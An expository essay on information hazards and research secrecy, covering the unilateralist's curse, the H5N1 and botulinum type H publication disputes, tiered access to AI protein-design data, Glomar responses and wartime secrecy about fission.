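| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
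| Critical | Don't do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls into the intermediate group. Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid is least reliable for unlikely disasters, because a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can receive the same score. For a disaster that would kill a million people, a 0.01% chance means 100 expected deaths and a 1% chance means 10,000. They recommend estimating the expected harm directly in such cases.

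The grid also has no score for benefits. A finding that would speed up a vaccine falls into the same risk group as an equally dangerous finding with no use. The center's leaders have to weigh the benefits separately, using the researchers' written answers. They can convene a board that includes outside experts, but they make the final decision themselves, even though the center's reputation may depend on the paper. The protocol in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* is stricter about outside review, requiring a named external reviewer for more important claims even when a company's own safety team provides the technical expertise.

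### Where experts disagree

A questionnaire can make researchers state their estimates, but they still need evidence for them. Software analysts can count rediscoveries of flaws and measure how long patches take, but nobody has a comparable count of the people who would misuse a biological result if they saw it. Even the best-known case is hard to interpret. Atanda and colleagues report that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western scientific publications, and that the group copied methods from journals but never carried out the attack it planned. Lewis and colleagues trace al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons to public American concern about bioterrorism. Both accounts may be correct, but neither provides a probability that anyone could use in deciding whether to publish another paper.

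Experts can also disagree about whether a particular paper should have been published. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the paper raised the fear that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. As Lewis and his co-authors recount, the Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger. Some critics thought the paper did only harm, but other experts thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

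Scientists at the same Australian institution complained instead that the result was predictable and that the researchers should never have attempted the work. If the result was predictable, a skilled attacker could have predicted it too, and publication gave away less than the critics feared. These experts disagreed about every term in the formula: who would misuse the result, who would use it well and who would have worked it out anyway.

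Authors usually have to make this judgment about their own work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts influence the sources that AI search engines cite, defends its own publication. It argues that sellers already offer to manipulate these citations, that measurements help defenders more than manipulators, and that silence would leave policymakers without evidence. The authors withhold the tools that would make misuse easier, and say so. Readers can examine this reasoning, but it comes from people who had already done the work and wanted to publish it.

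### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement becomes more dangerous when several people hold the same result and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such a group will act too often even if every member has good motives. Suppose ten scientists independently make the same discovery and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, and so a 90% chance of staying silent. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

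1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With an error rate of 10%, that chance is 41% for five people and 88% for twenty. This can happen even when nobody is reckless, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

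The formula assumes that the scientists make their mistakes independently, but they may have read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories. If all ten followed one adviser who was wrong 10% of the time, the risk would stay at 10%. If they all followed the adviser in half of cases and judged independently in the rest, it would be about 38%. The 65% figure is therefore too high for a close-knit field, although the risk still grows with the number of scientists as long as they sometimes judge independently.

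The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed correctly that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues about the idea. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat. His decision depended on an estimate that can vary from person to person, though Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that he was wrong to speak.

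Their remedy is a "principle of conformity". Someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. In the example, each scientist's chance of wrongly publishing would have to fall from 10% to about 1% to bring the group's risk back down to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways of following the principle:

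- The scientists can pool their evidence and reasoning. This may resolve the disagreement, but telling the others may itself spread the dangerous information.
- Each scientist can assume that she is the most optimistic of the group and ask whether she would still publish. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead if her estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two people the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four it should be above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error.
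- The scientists can keep their own opinions but let a law, a vote or one chosen person decide. Even a rule that the tallest scientist decides would reduce the risk from 65% to 10%. If publication required six of the ten to vote for it, the risk would be about 1 in 6,800, as long as their errors were independent.

A scientist who can't safely contact the others can imagine the vote instead, and publish only if she thinks most of them would agree. This suits information hazards well because she doesn't have to reveal anything, but she must guess correctly what people she may never have met would think.

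The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something useful. Suppose ten reviewers must all approve a valuable paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is again about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Under the principle of conformity, each reviewer should then be slower to object. An institution that gives everyone a veto to prevent reckless publication makes it more likely that useful work is blocked, though a mistaken veto is often easier to reverse than a mistaken publication.

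The main objection to the principle is historical. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on GreaterWrong, points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record doesn't clearly support them. Many advances began with people most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the documents, he would probably have kept them secret.

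Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that an imagined vote could include the people a decision affects. They also argue that other pressures may once have made people too reluctant to act alone, and that the curse happened to offset this reluctance. On that view, the principle should carry more weight where people already have reasons to disclose. Ellsberg's colleagues had strong reasons to keep quiet, whereas academic biologists have reasons to publish because, as Lewis and his co-authors observe, universities seldom grant tenure for papers that a scientist chose not to publish.

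## Open withholding by redaction, delay and restricted access

A scientist who decides against full publication can still tell her readers that she is withholding something. Redaction means removing the dangerous part of a paper and publishing the rest. Delay means holding back some or all of the paper until a certain date or an event such as the arrival of a vaccine. Restricted access means giving the complete version to people who apply and qualify. A journal can combine these methods by printing a redacted paper, sending complete copies to approved laboratories and publishing the missing data a few years later.

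Open withholding requires someone to hold the complete version securely, a rule about who may apply for it, and someone to check the applicants, preferably not an author, who may be competing with them. The authors also have to decide when the restriction ends. Without these arrangements, colleagues will know that a paper is incomplete but have no way to get the rest.

### Bird flu and the missing channel

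In 2011 two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Natural H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. The NIH didn't realize that anyone could misuse the results until the groups submitted their papers, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for Congress.

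The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, first reviewed the papers in October 2011. It recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In December the government passed the recommendation on to the authors and editors as a request, because it had no power over the journals. The NIH also promised secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need, according to a statement in a National Academies timeline.

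Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the editors of both journals put off their decision until they knew how this would work. Steinbruner, a researcher who had studied a similar scenario with collaborators about five years earlier, had already concluded that the government would need such a system. He was frustrated that it still didn't exist.

Gottron and Shea list the questions that officials would have had to answer first:

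- Who would store the details and control access to them?
- How would that body judge applicants, including researchers who entered the field later?
- What would stop recipients from passing the details on, or from publishing new work that revealed them?
- How could the details cross national borders legally?

The last question proved especially difficult because of export controls, which restrict sending abroad equipment and information that could help someone make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share it openly. NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that both groups lost the exemption when they reluctantly agreed to limit distribution. Foreign experts at the board's next meeting could read the revised papers only under special export licences and had to return their copies afterwards. The agreement to keep the details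 from terrorists therefore also made it harder for the two groups to show them to other flu researchers.

Other experts doubted that restricted access would achieve much even if it were legal. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 experts, mainly flu researchers, who judged the idea impractical and favoured full publication. They also thought it conflicted with an international agreement under which countries supply flu samples and share in the benefits of the research. If the United States held back results, some countries might stop sending samples. *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert, thought restricting the papers would gain little because many flu researchers had already seen them. Fouchier had also presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board's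 first review, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12–6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought that the revised papers wouldn't help anyone misuse the research in the near term, and that the findings might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would help an attacker immediately, while the health benefits would take longer.

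The vote is weak evidence about whether redaction was a good idea, because redaction was no longer an option. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told NPR that officials had ruled out any system for sharing the details with only some people. That left the board to choose between full publication and none. Members on both sides still asked the government to create a controlled-access system for future cases.

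Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the organizers hadn't invited experts he had recommended, and he called the classified security briefing incomplete, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government kept its export controls on Fouchier's work for longer, and *Science* published his paper on 22 June. The editors of *Nature* announced that in future they wouldn't consider redacting key details or limiting a paper to selected readers, while the editors of *Science* supported an international system for doing so.

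### A toxin that nobody else could test

The following year another journal, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, did publish redacted papers. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found what they considered a new botulinum toxin, "type H", in a sample from a sick baby. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis and are the most poisonous substances known. The team reported that the available antitoxins didn't work against type H, and asked the journal to publish the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence.

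The journal normally requires authors to put sequences in a public database, but it made an exception and explained why in an editorial. According to Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery*, the journal planned to add the sequence once someone had made an antitoxin. Readers therefore knew what was missing, why, and what had to happen before it was added.

Some scientists would have preferred delay to redaction. Fouchier thought Arnon's team should have waited for an antitoxin and then published everything together. One of the journal's reviewers had given similar advice, because the papers had little medical value without the sequence. But David Relman, an NSABB member who had opposed full publication of the flu papers, thought Arnon's team had done the right thing.

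The larger problem was that Arnon didn't give other experts the sequence or, for a long time, the bacteria that made the toxin. The journal's editors later said they had expected him to share both. The table combines dates from NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), an NPR follow-up from that December, and CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asks Arnon for the bacteria |
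| May 2012 | Officials from several federal agencies repeat the request at a meeting with him |
| October 2013 | The journal publishes the papers without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the bacteria |
| December 2014 | The CDC announces that an existing antitoxin works, and government scientists publish the sequence |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their full results |

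Government scientists could not test the claim until January 2014, three months after publication and more than two years after the CDC's first request. They found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile protected mice, and tests on nerve cells gave the same result. In NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), the CDC's Robert Tauxe described the toxin as a natural hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, suggested that the California team might have used a weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess. The concern still had some basis, since a later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, reports that antitoxins neutralize this toxin much less efficiently than they neutralize the standard types.

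The journal had made the release of the sequence depend on an antitoxin. A suitable one was apparently already available, but other experts couldn't confirm this without the bacteria or the sequence. Secrecy was therefore delaying the tests that would have shown it was no longer needed. It also caused other problems. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Germany, said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories recognize patients with the toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, pointed out that nobody could tell whether type H was new.

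The public also heard a false account of who had wanted the secrecy, and people cannot judge a decision to withhold unless they hear the real reasons for it. The California department told reporters that it had withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, but in April 2014 its director admitted that this was wrong. Federal officials had supported publication, and their main request was for the bacteria. In September 2012 an NIH official, Michael Kurilla, warned Arnon that without the bacteria he would "declare defeat" on a possible gap in the country's defences.

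Arnon's caution still had some support. Leonard Smith, an army scientist who had wanted the bacteria sooner, called it a judgment call and declined to say whether Arnon was right. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised the journal for warning readers while removing the dangerous details. But he thought the sequence could have been shared with other laboratories under confidentiality agreements. Because it wasn't, scientists had to work it out again from the bacteria. Keim suggested that an independent third party could hold such data, or that a "sunset clause" could force its eventual release.

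### Tiered access to protein designs

A study of AI-designed proteins put a version of Keim's proposal into practice ten years later. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to redesign the sequence of a known toxin. The Tech (2025) reports that they sent the new sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed the screening. When Horvitz's team took a paper on this work to a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the White House National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

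Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that thousands of redesigned sequences could get past screening. A team from several organizations then developed and deployed better screening software. The full study appeared in *Science* in October 2025, two years after the workshop, but without some of its data and code.

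The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organization, controls access to the rest. Horvitz described the arrangement in *When AI Meets Biology*, a blog post from the same month:

1. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers according to how dangerous it is, from summaries to the software that produced the designs.
2. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
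3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
4. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.
5. IBBIS can lift the restrictions if the material stops being dangerous, and another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS closes.

This answers most of the questions left unanswered in the H5N1 dispute. It also avoids the conflict of interest in the type H case, where Arnon decided whether to help researchers in his own field. Its weakest point comes after approval, because nobody can take back a file once a user has copied it to someone else.

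Restricting access also protects only this material, and other people may be able to produce something similar. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* cites an investigation in which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience classed 13 biological design tools as high-risk. Eight of them were open source, so anyone can download and change them. If attackers could repeat the work, most of the protection comes from the improved screening, and withholding mainly gives DNA companies time to install it.

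Researchers can sometimes avoid producing dangerous material. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues investigated the same concern using harmless proteins instead of dangerous ones. A journal can publish data on a harmless protein with far less worry about who will read it.

### Deadlines for software flaws

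Microsoft calls its response to the protein problem "cybersecurity-style". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the company that makes the software, waits for a patch and then publishes the details. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. One weakness is that a company reluctant to pay for a patch can keep asking for more time.

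Many researchers therefore set a deadline in advance, so the company knows from the start that the details will be published whether or not it acts. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to release a patch. If a company releases one in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch, the team normally publishes when the 90 days run out.

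Coordinated disclosure usually begins with undeclared silence, which lasts until the patch or the details appear. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that makes this stage more open. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the company and product, the date of the report and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. It mainly wanted to warn manufacturers who build the software into their own products, because these manufacturers often take a long time to pass a patch on to their customers. The notice also lets anyone see how long a company has known about a problem, although attackers can read it too.

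A deadline like this suits software because patches are usually quick to write. In the type H case, the journal was waiting for an antitoxin but set no date, and nobody had a duty to make an antitoxin or to check whether an existing one worked. A fixed deadline in biology could lead to the release of a hazardous sequence before any treatment existed. A compromise would be to set a date on which independent experts must either release the material or publicly explain why they are withholding it.

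### Staged and restricted AI models

AI companies have used both delay and restricted access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, with a small version in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. By then two graduate students had already published their own copy of the largest model, so the last few months of delay gave little protection.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their models' strongest cybersecurity abilities. Axios reported in September, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and withdraw their access, which a laboratory can't do once it has sent out a genetic sequence. However, OpenAI holds the model, judges the danger and chooses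 the testers, so it has much more control over its restrictions than Wittmann and colleagues have over theirs.

### What US policy covers

The US government issued its first general policy on dangerous biological research on 28 March 2012, the day before the NSABB met to reconsider the flu papers. It required agencies to look for risky projects while the work was under way, so that dangers would be found before a paper was ready to print. NIH checked 785 projects that used the pathogens and toxins on the policy's list and identified ten as research of concern. An agency could plan in advance how to communicate the results of such projects. If that wasn't enough, it could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop funding it.

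The policy covered only certain government-funded experiments on listed pathogens and toxins. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* reports that the NSABB later acknowledged that successive federal policies had covered only a small fraction of the relevant work. It also cites an analysis which found that the board had rarely given advice on difficult experiments and had stopped offering it after the H5N1 dispute. In that analysis, Snyder and colleagues proposed an independent authority that would give routine technical help and let scientists report mistakes without punishment.

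The government's broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, until a new policy was ready. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the planned policy, and also called for a strategy for research that isn't federally funded. The framework that RAND's Meselson Center posted that October, after the 120 days had passed, still used the planned policy's definition of worrying research.

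The order deals mainly with which experiments the government will fund and how it will supervise them. It doesn't create the secure channel that the NSABB asked for in 2012. A scientist who wants to share a dangerous result with only some colleagues still has to find an organization willing to hold it, as Wittmann and colleagues did with IBBIS.

### Whether more secrecy would have helped

Concealing the redactions would not have reduced the trouble caused by either the flu papers or the type H papers. Export controls would also have applied to secret sharing of the flu data. In the type H case, the journal had said that the sequence was missing, so Johnson and Rummel knew that it existed and whom to ask for it. Reporters could ask who had made the decision, and the California department eventually had to correct its account. If the papers had seemed complete, the false claim about the antitoxins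 might have lasted longer.

Declared withholding can therefore protect technical details while leaving the decision open to criticism, provided that a suitable organization holds the details and the restriction can end. It is much less useful against an idea hazard, where the conclusion itself is dangerous. Under the NSABB's original plan for the flu papers, every reader would still have learned that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals. The board wanted health officials to have this warning, but publishing it in a journal would also give it to everyone else. An author who wants to keep such a conclusion secret has to say nothing about it, or describe what she is withholding too vaguely for readers to guess it.

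## When silence gives the secret away

Saying nothing can also fail to protect a secret, because people draw conclusions from a refusal to answer. If a laboratory answers every question about its viruses except one, listeners will suspect that the missing answer is dangerous.

### Why only the guilty stay silent

Economists have worked out when this happens. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a salesman who knows more about his product than the buyer does. The salesman can withhold any fact but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check his claims or the law forbids lying. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He credited another economist, Sanford Grossman, with essentially the same argument, also published in 1981.

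Suppose ten people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, and only the sellers know which car is which. If they all keep quiet, buyers will pay the average, $5,500. The owners of the five best cars can get more by proving what their cars are worth. Buyers then know that a silent seller has one of the five worst cars, worth $3,000 on average, so the owners of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars speak up too. That lowers the average for the rest to $2,000, which gives the owner of the $3,000 car a reason to speak, and then the owner of the $2,000 car. Only the owner of the worst car gains nothing by speaking, and buyers can now infer from her silence that her car is worth $1,000. Economists call this unravelling.

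Scientists are in a similar position, since a biologist with a harmless result wants to publish it and get the credit. If biologists stay silent only about dangerous results, anyone who notices the silence can infer that they found something dangerous. The silence doesn't reveal what the results are, which may be enough protection against a data hazard but not against an idea hazard.

Milgrom's result requires the buyer to know that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom called this assumption extreme, because it means the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". If nobody knows that a biologist did an experiment, her silence looks the same as the silence of a colleague who never tried it. Silence also reveals less when everyone has to leave something out. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman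 reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes only that each missing fact is no better than the worst one he has heard.

Withholding information without saying so is safest when nobody expects an announcement. A scientist who says she is withholding something confirms that there is something to find.

### Refusing harmless questions too

An institution can stop the unravelling by refusing to answer some harmless questions as well. Suppose it receives 1,000 questions, 5% of them have hazardous answers, and it refuses all 50 of those. If it also refuses a share s of the harmless questions, the chance that any given refusal conceals a hazard is

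0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × s).

| Harmless questions refused | Harmless answers lost | Total refusals | Chance that a refusal conceals a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| One in five | 190 | 240 | 21% |
| Half | 475 | 525 | 10% |
| All | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

If the institution withholds 190 harmless answers, the chance that a refusal conceals a hazard falls from 100% to 21%. Withholding the other 760 as well lowers it only to 5%. An adversary who investigates every refusal would have to look into about five to find one hazard in the first case, and 20 in the second.

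Refusing every question gives listeners no new information, but it can't remove suspicions they already have. If a leaked document has made them 80% sure a hazard exists, they will still be 80% sure after the refusal. An institution that refuses only some harmless questions must choose them unpredictably. If the harmless questions it refuses are all dull, refusing an interesting one will still look suspicious.

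The policy is also hard to keep up, for the same reason that Milgrom's salesman speaks. An official accused of something he didn't do will want to deny it, and every denial makes the next refusal more revealing. The institution therefore has to commit to the policy before it knows which questions will come. It can do this openly by announcing that it never comments on certain subjects and explaining why. People will then know that it withholds information, but not when it has anything to withhold.

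### The *Glomar Explorer*

Lawyers call this non-committal policy a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used in the early 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. The public believed that the businessman Howard Hughes was using it to mine the seabed. The attempt to raise the submarine was only partly successful, according to the National Archives post *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer*. The post's title also shows that the phrase “neither confirm nor deny” was in use before the ship became famous.

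When the story began to leak in 1975, the CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded many news organizations to hold it until someone else published it. The columnist Jack Anderson broke the story on 18 March, and the government, on Colby's advice, refused to comment. The refusal itself became news. Unredacted (2012), a blog about government records, recounts that the next day's *Los Angeles Times* carried the headline "Administration Won't Talk About Sub Raised by CIA".

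The journalist Harriet Phillippi then used the Freedom of Information Act to request records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. Merely confirming that the records existed would have linked it to the ship. In *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, compared this reply to refusing to show her a document that said either "yes, we have records" or "no, we don't". The court accepted that a judge might have to read secret explanations for such a refusal, but ruled that the agency must first justify itself in public, in as much detail as possible, so that Phillippi could challenge its reasons. It sent the case back to the lower court.

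In 1977 the new Carter administration abandoned the refusal and admitted that the CIA had 154 such documents. It released 16 of them in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld the other four. Phillippi kept suing for the missing material but lost. In *Phillippi v. Cent. Intelligence Agency* (1981), the same court reasoned that the submarine story might be a cover for some other mission. Judge Wilkey wrote that even if nothing was left to hide, "that itself may be worth hiding", because foreign intelligence services could learn to tell true stories from false ones if the CIA treated them differently.

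His reasoning matches the arithmetic in the table, but he also wanted to preserve the CIA's ability to spread false stories. A non-committal answer is not itself false, but it can keep a false story told elsewhere from being exposed.

The policy also left the public without a reliable account of what had happened. Without one, news outlets published conflicting reports (Bennett, 2024), some saying that the CIA had recovered torpedoes and a journal about Soviet codes, and others that it had recovered the entire submarine with its missiles. An agency can also use the response when it has no good reason for secrecy, which outsiders will find hard to detect. ACLU of DC's *Connell v. CIA*, a page about a lawsuit filed in 2023, accuses the CIA of misusing the response.

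An agency can no longer refuse to confirm or deny that it has records once it has acknowledged having them. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) reports that the CIA lost a case about records on drone strikes for this reason. In a similar case against the National Security Agency, the government won despite widespread news reports because the agency itself had acknowledged nothing.

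### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret before the Second World War, at first without government help. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from private papers and interviews. The effort began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

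In January 1939, in New York, Szilard heard that uranium atoms could split. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. Szilard suggested secrecy, and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He said that physicists in New York might decide to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission, but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March it reported that fission releases neutrons.

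The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

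Two prominent British physicists promised support, and so did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept but agreed. Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his group doubted that everyone would honour an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees only loosely attached to the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose credit and funding. They had also seen a news report that wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced their result. Szilard explained that the American work concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot cabled that he wanted to publish.

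On 22 April his group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. As in the unilateralist's curse, one group had made the decision for everyone by publishing.

### The committee that kept the dates

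Szilard tried again after war broke out in Europe. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on nuclear reactors and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. He asked the US government's uranium committee to organize secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists extra, since they would be giving up publications before they had established their reputations. At the committee's meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

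That spring Fermi and a student measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper in which Turner had unknowingly pointed to the easiest way to make a bomb.

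Two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with bombs, then published part of the same idea in June 1940. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee passed sensitive papers to a few researchers and kept them out of the journals. Breit expected to publish them one day with an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit and with their original dates, so that those who waited wouldn't lose their claim to be first. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) describes four fission papers from 1940 that Patrick Blackett, a British government adviser, sent for safekeeping because secrecy prevented their publication.

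The American committee apparently protected something valuable. German scientists measured carbon for themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Publication might also have helped America's allies, since French scientists who escaped to England, and the British who followed their lead, made the same mistake about carbon.

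### What Flyorov noticed

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had worked on uranium before he joined the air force. He had already failed to persuade colleagues and officials to restart nuclear research when he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on the subject. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, according to a New York Review of Books review of a history by David Holloway. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project. An encyclopedia entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, mentions a series of letters from the front.

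The case fits Milgrom's model well. Flyorov knew that American physicists had been publishing on uranium, so he could tell that something was missing. Someone who didn't follow the field would have noticed nothing. But he could infer from the gap only that a project probably existed, not the figure for carbon or the contents of Turner's paper. Weart reports that Soviet scientists at first didn't seriously consider carbon either.

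His letter may also have mattered less than the story suggests, and the reviewer doubts it would have made a difference by itself. The Soviet project officially began on 28 September 1942, the date of Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942). Stalin acted because of both his own scientists and intelligence reports about the British and American work, according to the same archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, the project's scientific director. Spies were already reporting on that work, so a full set of harmless uranium papers in the journals might not have delayed Stalin.

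Silence can also mislead people who try to interpret it. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a claim that Soviet scientists became suspicious when no American responded to a discovery Flyorov had published in 1940. The blog points out that the Soviet Union's pact with Hitler was another good reason not to reply. In the spring of 1940, the US government's uranium committee was barely active, and worried physicists, not the government, were holding papers back. Inferring from the missing papers that year that America was already building a bomb would have been premature.

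Breit's committee would have had to do more than withhold uranium papers to hide the gap they left. It let some harmless papers through, but apparently too few to make the journals look normal. It could have asked physicists to write convincing but unimportant papers on uranium, which would have come close to deception. Or it could have held back papers across much of physics so that no one subject stood out, but that would have delayed a lot of harmless research.

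### Bans that attract readers

Censors can also draw attention to information that few people would otherwise have noticed. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer in the British security service. Bostrom calls it a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The attempt very probably helped sales, though nobody knows how many copies the book would have sold without it. Sales also don't measure harm, since most readers had no use for secrets about spying.

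In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the US government sued to stop a small magazine from printing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no access to classified documents, but by insisting that his article contained secrets, officials told everyone who followed the case that he was at least partly right. A judge blocked the article in March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter covering similar ground, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. The lawsuit had delayed the article but also made it famous. These events don't show whether the article helped anyone build a weapon.

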